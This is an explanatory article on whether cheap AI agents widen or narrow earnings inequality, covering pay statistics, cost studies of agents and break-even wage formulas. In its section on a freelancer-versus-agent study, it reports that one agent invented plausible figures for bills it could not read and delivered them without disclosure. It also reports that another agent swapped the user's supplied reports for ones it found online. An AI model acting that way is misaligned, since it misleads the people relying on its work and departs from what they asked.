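# Cheap AI agents, low-paid work and earnings inequality

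## What are cheap AI agents, low-paid work and earnings inequality?

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks of several steps by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a company database. It is built on a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Agents can now do some office and online tasks for a small fraction of what employers pay people to do them. Labour economists study whether this widens or narrows the gap between high and low earners, as they did with other machines long before language models existed.

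An agent leaves less of the work to the worker than a chatbot does. Suppose a customer writes to a shop because a lamp arrived broken. A clerk with a chatbot pastes in the message and gets a draft reply, which saves a few minutes, but the clerk still has to find the order, check the refund policy, send the money and correct the draft. An agent with access to the shop's systems does these steps itself, in a loop. The model produces an instruction, such as to look up the order, ordinary software executes it, and the result goes back into the model as text. The model then produces the next instruction, and this continues until the refund and the reply have been sent. A person may approve the refund at the end or may see only unusual cases, so the clerk may have nothing to do for the broken lamp.

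That still doesn't eliminate the clerk's job, because a job consists of several tasks. A general office clerk might enter records in a database, answer the phone, sort the post and deal with visitors. An agent can enter the records but can't sort the post.

Suppose an office has ten such clerks, and each spends two days of a five-day week on records. An agent that takes over all of that work frees twenty working days a week, equal to the hours of four full-time clerks. The employer could keep six clerks and divide the phones and the post among them, in which case four people would lose their jobs even though the agent can't do all of anyone's job. It could also keep all ten and answer the phone faster. But if the agent makes so many mistakes that the clerks spend their two days checking its entries, little changes except that the employer also pays for the software. Economists call it displacement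 when a machine reduces demand for workers by taking over tasks they were paid to do. They call it augmentation when a worker produces more in a task that the worker still does.

### How to measure the gap

Economists usually measure earnings inequality by ranking workers from lowest to highest paid and comparing pay at fixed points in the ranking. A tenth of workers earn less than the 10th percentile, half earn less than the 50th (the median), and nine-tenths earn less than the 90th. The 90/10 ratio is pay at the 90th percentile divided by pay at the 10th. It equals the 90/50 ratio, which covers the upper half of the ranking, multiplied by the 50/10 ratio, which covers the lower half. A fall in these ratios is called compression. Polarisation means that jobs or pay grow at the top and the bottom relative to the middle, so inequality in the two halves can move in opposite directions. All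 of these measures compare workers with one another and leave out profits. The labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, takes profits into account.

In the third quarter of 2026, full-time workers in the United States earned $634 a week at the 10th percentile, $1,232 at the median and $2,919 at the 90th percentile, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quartiles and selected deciles of usual weekly earnings* (2026). For a 40-hour week, that is about $16, $31 and $73 an hour. The 90/10 ratio is 4.6, the product of a 90/50 ratio of 2.4 and a 50/10 ratio of 1.9.

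The bottom half of the British pay distribution is much narrower. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, put median hourly pay at £17.96 in April 2025, with only 2.5% of employee jobs below £11.97. The Living Wage Foundation's *Employee Jobs Paid Below the Real Living Wage 2025* (2026) counted 14.6% of jobs below a voluntary benchmark, which was £12.60 outside London. These counts suggest a 10th percentile near £12.50 and a 50/10 ratio of about 1.4. The news site bbc.bm reported from the same ONS survey that a full-time employee needed £1,473.50 a week to be in the top tenth, or roughly £39 an hour for a 37.5-hour week. That makes the British 90/10 ratio a little over 3, though this is a rough figure because the top number covers only full-timers and the bottom one covers part-timers as well.

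Much of the difference at the bottom comes from the minimum wage. The ONS bulletin calls a job low-paid if its hourly pay is below two-thirds of the median, a definition it takes from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries. One in five UK employees fell below that line a decade ago. By April 2026 only 2.8% did, according to the Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years*, which puts the recent halt down to a minimum wage that now merely keeps pace with the median after years of faster increases. The legal floor has been £12.71 an hour since April 2026, as the pay researchers at IDR (2026) note, and pay bunches just above it. Apply the two-thirds test to American full-time workers and the line falls at $821 a week. A quarter of them earn less than $849, so nearly a quarter are low-paid by the standard that catches fewer than 3% in Britain. (The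 comparison is loose, weekly pay against hourly, but the gap is far too big for that to explain.)

### Who earns low wages

Most low-paid people don't work at a desk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), based on an employer survey that includes part-time jobs, counted 155.5 million US jobs in May 2025, with median pay of $24.51 an hour and a mean of $33.54. Eight of the ten largest occupations paid less than the mean. The table below lists them. Job counts come from the bureau's *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026), and pay comes from its *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026). Hourly pay in the table is annual pay divided by 2,080 hours, the bureau's standard working year.

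| Occupation | Jobs (millions) | Mean hourly pay | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 | $15.46 | physical, face to face |
| Cashiers | 3.1 | $15.95 | face to face |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.3 | $17.37 | physical, face to face |
| Retail salespersons | 3.9 | $17.94 | face to face |
| Stockers and order fillers | 2.8 | $19.01 | physical |
| Hand labourers and freight, stock and material movers | 3.0 | $20.32 | physical |
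| General office clerks | 2.5 | $22.32 | desk |
| Customer service representatives | 2.6 | $22.40 | desk |

The eight occupations total 26.1 million jobs, of which 5.1 million, about one in five, are desk jobs. The other 21 million involve lifting, serving, stacking or looking after people, and a software agent can't do physical work. It might still take over one task in such a job, such as taking orders at a drive-through window, but not the rest.

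The two desk occupations, clerks and customer service representatives, are also the best paid of the eight, with average pay within about a tenth of the US hourly median. If low pay means less than two-thirds of that median, or $16.34 an hour, only fast food workers and cashiers are low-paid on average. Some clerks certainly earn $15 an hour, but an agent that replaces clerks mostly affects workers some way above the bottom of the pay scale, which greatly affects how the ratios change.

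Pay follows the same order across broader groups of full-time workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026) reports median weekly pay in the third quarter of 2026 of $811 for the 16.3 million people in service occupations (cooks, cleaners, guards, care aides), $936 for the 8.9 million in transport and material moving, and $1,011 for the 12.7 million in office and administrative support. More than two-thirds of those office workers are women. In Britain, the ONS found low pay most common in hospitality, at 16.2% of jobs, and in "elementary occupations" such as cleaning and shelf-filling, at 11.1%. Part-timers were about five times as likely as full-timers to be low-paid.

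Desk work is not always low-paid, either. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey, 10.5 million Americans work in business and financial operations, also at screens, and they earn a mean of $45.78 an hour, twice what the clerks earn. An occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do, therefore has to be measured separately from its pay.

Both American surveys leave out the self-employed. They therefore miss freelancers who are paid per item to label images or transcribe recordings, and whose work is about as close as any person's to what AI agents do.

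### A workforce of 100

A made-up workforce shows how the arrival of agents can push the 90/10 ratio up, push it down or leave it alone, depending on whom the agents replace, where those people go next, and whether anyone counts the ones who find no work. Of 100 workers, 20 are cleaners on $15 an hour, 20 are clerks on $20, 40 are middle earners on $30 and 20 are professionals on $60. The 10th percentile falls among the cleaners and the 90th among the professionals, so the 90/10 ratio is 60 divided by 15, or 4.0. (The real American ratio is higher mainly because the real 90th percentile is nearer $73.)

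| What happens | 10th | 50th | 90th | 90/10 | 90/50 | 50/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $15 | $30 | $60 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clerks move into cleaning, where pay falls to $13 | $13 | $30 | $60 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Professionals' pay falls to $45 | $15 | $30 | $45 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Clerks lose their jobs under a $15 wage floor (workers only) | $15 | $30 | $60 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

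In the first case, agents do the clerks' work. The clerks can only get cleaning jobs, so 40 people compete for work that used to employ 20, and cleaners' pay drops to $13 an hour. The ratio rises to 4.6, with all of the increase in the lower half of the distribution. Each clerk has lost $7 an hour, and each of the original cleaners has lost $2 even though agents can't clean. This spillover is why the topic includes low-paid physical workers.

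How much the 90/10 ratio changes depends on the size of the spillover. If cleaning firms could hire 20 more people at the old $15, the ratio would stay at 4.0, even though a fifth of the workforce had taken a 25% pay cut. This is because the ratio compares pay only at the 90th and 10th percentiles and doesn't measure changes between them.

If the agents are instead good at professional work, employers no longer need to pay $60 for it. Professional pay falls to $45 and the ratio drops to 3.0. This is a large compression, but the lowest-paid workers earn no more than before. Cleaners would gain only if the services they buy got cheaper, which a wage ratio doesn't measure.

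Suppose the legal minimum wage is $15 an hour and the cleaning firms already have all the staff they want at that rate. The clerks can't get cleaning jobs by accepting lower pay, so they end up with no work. Among the 80 people still employed, the 90/10 ratio is 4.0, as before. Average pay among employed people rises from $31 an hour to $33.75, because the clerks earned less than the average. If the 20 clerks are included with earnings of zero, the 10th percentile is zero and the ratio is undefined. If each clerk instead gets benefits worth $6 for every hour they used to work, and those count as income, the ratio is 10.

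Official earnings figures also leave out people without a wage. In the first quarter of 2020, the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded 116.9 million full-time workers in the United States, with median pay of $951 a week. In the next quarter, as the pandemic closed businesses, the number of full-time workers fell to 104.3 million and their median pay rose 6% to $1,008. The most likely reason is that the people who lost full-time work had earned less than those who kept it.

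## What does work by an AI agent cost compared with a person's?

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a long one. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the text given to the models) and $40 per million output tokens (the text they generate). The inference cost of a task is the total charge for its input and output tokens.

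An agent usually reads much more than it writes, because the software around the model feeds the record of the task back into it at every step. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to check a month of timesheets, reading 10,000 tokens on average and writing 500 at each step. Reading 400,000 tokens costs $3.20 and writing 20,000 costs 80 cents, so the job costs $4. Sellers often discount text the model has just read, so the real bill would probably be lower. If a person on $20 an hour needs an hour for the same job, the cost ratio (the agent's inference cost divided by the cost of paying the person) is 20%.

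That example is made up. Researchers have measured agents on real tasks. Most of the cost ratios they found are below 20%, but they mostly studied people who earn much more than $20 an hour.

### People and agents on the same 16 tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compares freelancers and AI agents on the same 16 computer tasks. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, started with the US Labor Department's database of what each occupation involves and kept the 287 occupations that use computers. They wrote or borrowed tasks that draw on five skills common in those occupations: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance data, modeling share prices and designing a company's web page.

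For each task, the researchers hired three people on the freelance site Upwork, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. Four AI agents also tried every task. Two were commercial products, ChatGPT Agent and Manus. The others were versions of OpenHands, a free open-source agent, one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4. Programs checked the results at several points in each task.

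The freelancers charged $24.79 a task on average. OpenHands cost $0.94 a task with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less). The team didn't estimate costs for the commercial agents. Where both a person and an agent completed a task, the agent took 88.3% less time.

The agents' work was worse, though. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than people's, and some failures were hard to see. One task was to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which the freelancers found trivial. An agent couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

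So $0.94 and $2.39 are prices per attempt. The expected price of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. If the more expensive OpenHands agent succeeded only one time in four, a success would cost $9.56, still well under half of what the freelancers charged. But this assumes that someone can identify the failures at no cost, and to catch the invented bills, a person would have to open the images again and compare every figure.

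Wang and colleagues saw some of this extra work among the freelancers, who could use AI tools themselves. Freelancers who used AI for single steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, while those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and repairing its output. This is weak evidence because the sample was so small, and the freelancers who handed over the whole task may have been less skilled to begin with.

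Dividing the steps between a person and an agent sometimes worked better. In a data task that Manus had failed, a person found the right files and the agent did the analysis, and together they finished 68.7% faster than the person alone. When the researchers showed an agent how people had worked through the bills one at a time, it filled in the spreadsheet correctly. All of these agents ran on models that are now well over a year old, so their failure rates are a poor guide to how often current models fail.

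### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

Most of the argument about agents' costs concerns software engineering, because METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has published so much data on it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that typically take a human engineer two hours.

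Within a few years, the tasks AI agents can complete have grown from ones that take people seconds to ones that take hours. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, asked whether developers were achieving that growth by using ever more computing power. If the cost of a task rises faster than its length, agents become less competitive with people as they become more capable.

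Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows as the spending allowed on a task rises. He divided the spending by the horizon to get a price per hour of human work. Human engineers cost about $120 an hour. At their cheapest points, the models cost from 40 cents an hour, for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3.

Models cost much more per hour on tasks near the limit of their abilities. Grok 4's cost rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. o3 reached $350 an hour, nearly three times the engineer's rate, on tasks it failed half the time. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. He warned that the OpenAI figures might be several times too high because METR had estimated them from an older model's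 prices.

A bigger problem with the method is that the chart's spending axis shows a cap on what the agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks use much less than the cap. Suppose an agent does one-hour tasks for $1 each and occasionally completes a four-hour task for $10. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of all lengths, so the four-hour successes help raise it, say to 1.6 hours. Those successes require a cap of at least $10. Dividing the cap by the horizon gives $6.25 an hour, even though the agent did the one-hour tasks for $1 each.

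METR also publishes records of individual runs, and a 2026 reply to Ord used them to estimate what agents had spent. For each model, it selected tasks about as long as the model's time horizon and multiplied the tokens used in each successful run by their price. The median successful run cost roughly 3% of what a person would have cost, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas under Ord's method it needs a spending cap of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. Across the models, dividing the cap by the horizon gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful runs.

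In the same records, agents limited to spending 1/32 of the human cost of a task can do somewhat shorter tasks than agents with no spending limit. But the length of the tasks they can do within that budget has doubled about every three months since 2024, the same pace as with no limit.

Counting only successful attempts understates what agents cost, for two reasons. First, half of all attempts fail at the time horizon, so if a failure costs as much as a success, the 3% becomes 6%. Counting failures noticeably raised the medians for OpenAI's early reasoning models (o1-preview, o1 and o3) but barely changed most of the others. Second, among tasks of a given length, agents are likely to succeed on the ones that are easier for them, and these use fewer tokens. The 3% therefore applies to the easier part of the work, and the rest might cost far more or be impossible for agents.

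The run records are much better evidence of what agents typically cost than Ord's chart is, because they are closer to the money actually spent. Ord's worry makes more sense for tasks at the very edge of a model's ability. It probably matters less for low-paid desk work, because tasks like entering a record or checking a timesheet are short, though the length of task a model can complete in programming may not carry over to office work.

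### Cheaper than a person, or not at all

If successful runs are nearly always cheap, there should be few tasks that an agent can do but only at a higher cost than a person. Tom Cunningham argues in *Expenditure on Agents* (2026) that an agent can generally either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. He says that a little spending on an agent gets a lot of work done, but beyond some point more spending achieves almost nothing.

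A company's spending on agents is a poor guide to how much work they do. Say a firm spends E dollars on agents and gets work worth V = f(E). It keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value, so f′(E) = 1. The elasticity, which is the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%, is f′(E) × E/V, so at that point it equals E/V. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, the firm spends $1 for every $10 of work it gets from agents and $1 for every $2 of work it gets from people. Agents could then do half the work, by value, for a sixth of the budget.

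Cunningham's short draft offers little evidence for the claim. METR (2026), which he later co-wrote, reports an experiment that allows a partial test. The experiment measured an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. The agent is the better buy only below that budget.

The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate from the code how many hours each step took. The estimates came to roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

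METR then started six models from the 78th record and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on inference and the computers used for experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, because their apparent gains were noise that disappeared when METR reran the programs. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, and GPT-5.5's was $2,300.

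The agents made little progress past the horizon. Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% at its horizon of $3,300, which is what $3,300 of human work would buy, and it ended at about 1.5% after spending thousands more. GPT-5.5 had gained 0.9% at its horizon and ended near 1%. These later gains show that the agents could do some work only at a higher price than people, so a strict version of Cunningham's claim fails, but there was little such work.

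This result depends heavily on how much the people are paid. When METR repeated the calculation assuming that a 1% gain costs only $1,000 of human labour, the horizons fell to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5. Nearly everything the agents achieved would then have cost more than a person's work, and Cunningham's claim would be wrong for this problem. Going from $2,500 to $1,000 is the same as cutting the engineers' pay from $150 an hour to $60. An agent that is much cheaper than a well-paid person may therefore not be cheaper than a low-paid person doing the same task.

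The agents' costs may also be too high here. The agents' experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its set-up wasted many of those experiments. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed gain and half of GPT-5.5's, because the rest came from brittle tricks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, a news article about the study, points out that METR tested none of that summer's newest models, such as Claude Fable 5. The agents also all worked alone, so the study leaves out people who use an agent as a tool.

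The pattern extends beyond NanoGPT. In a separate review of cost measures, METR says that on most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, and that this could change.

### Prices fall while bills rise

Any cost ratio goes out of date quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

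The price of a given level of ability falls fastest when that level is new, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32% a quarter after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until others catch up. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the longer report behind their article, bases the 13-fold figure on data since 2023.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier, lower estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They found that prices for a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

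Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that all the models in Ord's comparison were at the frontier when they came out, so it leaves out how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. If an agent can first do a job for $50,000 and the price falls tenfold a year, the job costs $500 two years later. The article also warns that developers often get these savings by training a small model to imitate a large one, and these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work.

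If office tasks followed the 13-fold trend, the timesheet job's cost ratio would fall from 20% to 1.5% in a year. The same fall would matter little for an engineer's task at 3%, because the employer already saves 97%, counting only inference costs, and would then save 99.8%. Falling prices therefore matter most where the worker is low-paid or the task needs many tokens.

Companies can face higher bills in the meantime, partly because they move to newer models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks grew 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and wrote out much longer reasoning before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. List prices sometimes rise too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at twice the price of its previous flagship, according to *Behold Mythos!*,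 an article on deeplearning.ai.

Customers also use more agent work when its price falls, so a rising bill isn't a sign that agents are losing their cost advantage over people. A firm that pays $1 each for 10,000 tasks spends $10,000. If the price falls to 10 cents and the firm finds 200,000 tasks worth doing, it spends $20,000. Its bill has doubled, even though agents now cost a tenth as much relative to workers as they did before.

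### How often is the work good enough?

An AI agent's low price only helps if the client accepts its work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether clients would accept agents' work on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them paid freelance jobs. Each project comes with the client's brief, the files needed and the finished human version. The work includes game development, product design, architecture and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half the projects cost $200 or less.

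Trained evaluators compare each agent's work with the human version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree more than 94% of the time. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

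That is a large change in 13 months, but even the best agent fails on 58.7% of projects. Suppose a client runs the agent on every project and hires a person whenever it fails. If each run costs $20 (a guess) and the failed projects cost no more to redo than the average project, the client pays $20 plus 58.7% of $633, or about $391 a project. That saves 38%. If the agent were free, the client would still pay $371. Raising the success rate from 41% to 60% would cut the cost to $273. Once runs are this cheap, further savings come almost entirely from a higher success rate.

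Mazeika and colleagues have a measure of this kind, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects if the client always uses the cheapest method that works:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheaper of human and agent cost for each project) ÷ (sum of human costs)

The formula sets the agent's cost to infinity where its work isn't acceptable, so a person does those projects. For example, three projects might cost $200, $600 and $1,000 when people do them, and an agent might be able to do only the smallest, for $10. Using the agent automates a third of the projects but cuts the total cost by only 10.6%, from $1,800 to $1,610. An agent that handles mostly small jobs therefore saves less money than its success rate suggests. The formula also assumes the client knows in advance which projects the agent will get right, and leaves out the cost of finding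 out.

The index excludes some kinds of remote work, such as projects that require talking to the client during the work. An employee's job involves a lot of such communication. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Clerical work

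Nearly all of these figures come from work that pays much better than a clerk's. The engineers in Ord's comparison cost $120 an hour, and METR assumed $150 for the NanoGPT contributors, while a general office clerk in the United States earns $22.32 an hour. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index paid roughly $22 an hour on average, but they were for work such as architectural drawings and video games rather than clerical tasks.

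In the study by Wang and colleagues, the tasks closest to a clerk's are the attendance check and the bills. They are too few to give a cost ratio for clerical work, and the agents that attempted them are old. Comparing the prices measured on software work with lower pay gives some idea of the size of the problem. The table does this for an engineer, a clerk, and a worker paid $16.34 an hour, which is two-thirds of the US median. The table's $3.60 is 3% of the engineer's $120.

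| Agent's cost per hour of human work | Engineer, $120 | Office clerk, $22.32 | Low-paid worker, $16.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 (Ord's cheapest models) | 0.3% | 2% | 2% |
| $3.60 (successful runs) | 3% | 16% | 22% |
| $13 (Grok 4 near its limit, by Ord's method) | 11% | 58% | 80% |
| $40 (o3 at its cheapest, by Ord's method) | 33% | 179% | 245% |

These ratios are based on 2025 prices and the assumption that an hour of clerical work takes as many tokens as an hour of programming. Both probably overstate the agents' cost, because prices have since fallen and routine entries may need less reasoning. Whatever an agent costs, that cost is more than five times as large a share of the clerk's pay as of the engineer's. If an agent cost $13 an hour, an employer would save $107 on each hour of the engineer's work and only $3.34 on the low-paid worker's, before paying anyone to check the result.

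## At what wage does it pay to replace a worker?

Paying someone to check the agent's work and keep its software running quickly uses up a saving of $3.34 an hour. These costs don't fall with the worker's wage. The break-even wage, which takes them into account, is the hourly labour cost above which replacing a worker on a task saves money.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a person takes h hours to do a task and costs the employer w dollars an hour, so the task costs w × h. The employer could instead let an agent try every task first. Each attempt costs c for inference and k for checking the result. Setting up the agent costs F, or F/N per task if it attempts N tasks in all. Some errors get past the check and cost an average of e per attempt, for example in refunds to the wrong customers. A share s of the attempts succeeds, and the person redoes the rest. The average cost of a task is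 then

c + k + F/N + e + (1 − s) × w × h

Replacement pays if this is less than w × h. Solving for w gives

w > (c + k + F/N + e) ÷ (s × h)

The top of the fraction is the cost of one attempt, and the bottom is the hours of human work that an average attempt saves.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of models on professional work, estimates savings with a similar sum. It adds the cost of running the model, the cost of an expert's review and, for the share of tasks where the model's work isn't good enough, the full cost of a person doing them. It leaves out the costs of set-up and of errors the expert misses.

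In a hypothetical example, a customer query takes a person six minutes, or 0.1 hours. Each attempt by the agent costs 75 cents: 30 cents for inference, 15 cents for checking, 20 cents for its share of the set-up and 10 cents for undetected errors. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, so an attempt saves an average of 0.06 hours of the person's work. Dividing $0.75 by 0.06 gives a break-even wage of $12.50 an hour.

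The 30 cents is at the high end. At the price of Claude Fable 5.2, an agent that reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 costs 28 cents. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* quotes $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.25 per million output tokens for an older, lightweight model. At those prices, the same task would cost less than a cent, though the cheaper model would probably fail more often.

Employers also pay payroll taxes and benefits, which in the United States add about 45% to the hourly wage on average. A labour cost of $12.50 an hour therefore corresponds to a wage of roughly $8.60. The percentage is probably lower for low-paid workers, who tend to get fewer benefits.

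The table changes one thing in the example at a time, for a set-up cost of $20,000 and an agent that attempts 100,000 queries.

| Change to the example | Cost per attempt | Break-even wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.75 | $12.50 |
| Inference falls to 3 cents | $0.48 | $8.00 |
| Inference is free | $0.45 | $7.50 |
| The agent succeeds on 80% of queries | $0.75 | $9.38 |
| The agent succeeds on 60%, but these are the quick ones | $0.75 | $18.75 |
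| There are only 5,000 queries | $4.55 | $75.83 |

Cutting the price of inference by 90% lowers the break-even wage by only 36%, to $8. Even free inference wouldn't make the agent cheaper than a worker who costs $7 an hour, unless one of the other costs also fell or the agent succeeded more often.

The row about quick queries matters because agents tend to succeed on easier tasks. Suppose a person would take four minutes on each query the agent resolves and nine on each one it fails. The average is still six minutes, but each attempt now saves an average of 2.4 minutes instead of 3.6. An employer who multiplies the number of resolved queries by the average handling time will overestimate the saving by 50%.

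Checking also costs more when the checker is paid more. If the checker earns the same as the worker whose task the agent takes over, and checking takes all of the 3.6 minutes saved, the agent saves no money, whatever the wage. This could easily happen with work like the bills in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### What checking, errors and set-up cost

According to McKinsey, tokens often make up 20 to 25% of an AI agent's variable running costs in banking customer service, and human oversight makes up 70 to 75%. If that is typical, free tokens would cut these costs by at most a quarter. Agents that write code use far more tokens, so cheaper tokens reduce their costs more.

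McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the runs when a bank uses agents to sign up customers. Higher volume lowers the cost per customer by spreading fixed costs. In McKinsey's example, a conversational agent that signs up 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, or $4 to $6 per customer, while one that signs up 5,000 costs $15,000 to $20,000, or $3 to $4 per customer. The whole process involves several agents and teams of overseers, and McKinsey estimates that its cost could fall from between $50 and $150 per customer to between $10 and $30. McKinsey sells advice on such projects, but its estimates suggest that a bank can save a lot even after paying for expensive oversight.

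*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports that electricity was the smallest cost of running agents on a small, locally owned computer, and labour was the largest. Before the agents could produce a usable result on a new type of task, someone had to write and calibrate a script to verify their answers. An office with 100,000 similar queries needs to do this once, but an office with the same number of queries split evenly among 100 types of task may need to do it 100 times.

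Undetected errors can be the largest cost. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams made up of people and agents, and counts the cost of developers, tokens and bugs that reach users. Developers cost more than agents in most of its scenarios, but the bugs cost more than the developers. This result depends on the assumed cost of a bug. A mistaken reply about a parcel usually costs less than a software bug, though a mistaken payment might not.

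Some outsourcing companies say that upkeep has already used up their savings. *As AI Costs Rise, Value of "Labor Savings" Erodes* (Ammachchi, 2026) quotes the technology chief of Call Force Global, which runs call centres in Latin America and the Caribbean, as saying that on some workflows AI now costs more than the labour it was meant to save. A director at UiPath, which sells automation software, says that companies leave continuing engineering work out of the comparison. Both have something to sell, and neither gives figures. The point about engineering is reasonable, though, and it means that the employer has to keep paying F as products, policies and models change, rather than just once.

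### Why cheap labour is harder to undercut

An employer saves s × (w − the break-even wage) for each hour of human work sent to the agent. In the example, that is $1.50 if the worker costs $15 an hour, $10.50 at $30 and $28.50 at $60. An employer who expects the same success rate and costs in each job, but can automate only one this year, should choose the $60-an-hour job.

In practice, an agent's success rate and costs differ between jobs. Professionals' tasks are often varied, and mistakes in them can be expensive. Much low-paid desk work consists of many short, similar tasks, which spreads the set-up cost and makes checking easier to standardise. These differences can outweigh the smaller saving per hour from replacing a low-paid worker. If an agent's break-even wage is $8 an hour for clerical work and $70 for professional work, it pays to replace a clerk earning $15 but not a professional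 earning $60.

When an AI agent completes a programming task, the run costs about $3.60 for each hour a human would need. If 60% of attempts succeed and there are no other costs, the break-even wage is $6 an hour, far below the US low-pay threshold of $16.34. But an offshore worker who costs, say, $5 an hour would still be cheaper than the agent, even before the employer paid for any checking.

Clerical work may need fewer tokens than programming, though. If it used a fifth as many per hour, the break-even wage would be $1.20 an hour. Whether the offshore worker kept the task would then depend on the cost of checking and set-up.

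Low pay also helps protect workers from being replaced by an agent, but the protection is uncomfortable because it depends on their pay staying low. Once the break-even wage for using an agent on a task is $8, a worker who costs $12 keeps the task only if the employer is slow to switch, has other reasons to keep people, or can cut the worker's pay.

### The price of a resolved query

A company that buys a finished customer service agent may pay per "outcome" rather than per token. *Get the #1 AI Agent*, the price page for one such agent, Fin, lists a charge of $0.99 per outcome, with a minimum of 50 outcomes a month and no set-up fee. In the simplest case, an outcome is a query after which the customer asks for no more help. Fin also charges when the agent completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end by handing the customer to a person, but not when the agent merely passes a conversation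 on.

Salesforce, a large seller of business software, charges $2 per resolution for its own agent. It doesn't count a query as resolved if it goes to a human representative, or if the customer abandons it or says the problem remains (Mitchell 2026, *Salesforce Debuts Help Agent & Outcome-Based Pricing One Week After Acquiring Fin*). Zendesk, a competitor, counts a query as resolved if the customer doesn't make contact again within three days. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin in September (Salesforce 2026), so it now owns products at both prices.

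With this kind of pricing, the buyer pays no fee for failed attempts. If the price per resolution is p, the break-even wage is p ÷ h, counting only the fee.

| Price per resolved query | If a person takes 6 minutes | If a person takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.99 (Fin) | $9.90 an hour | $4.95 an hour |
| $2 (Salesforce) | $20 an hour | $10 an hour |
| $3 | $30 an hour | $15 an hour |

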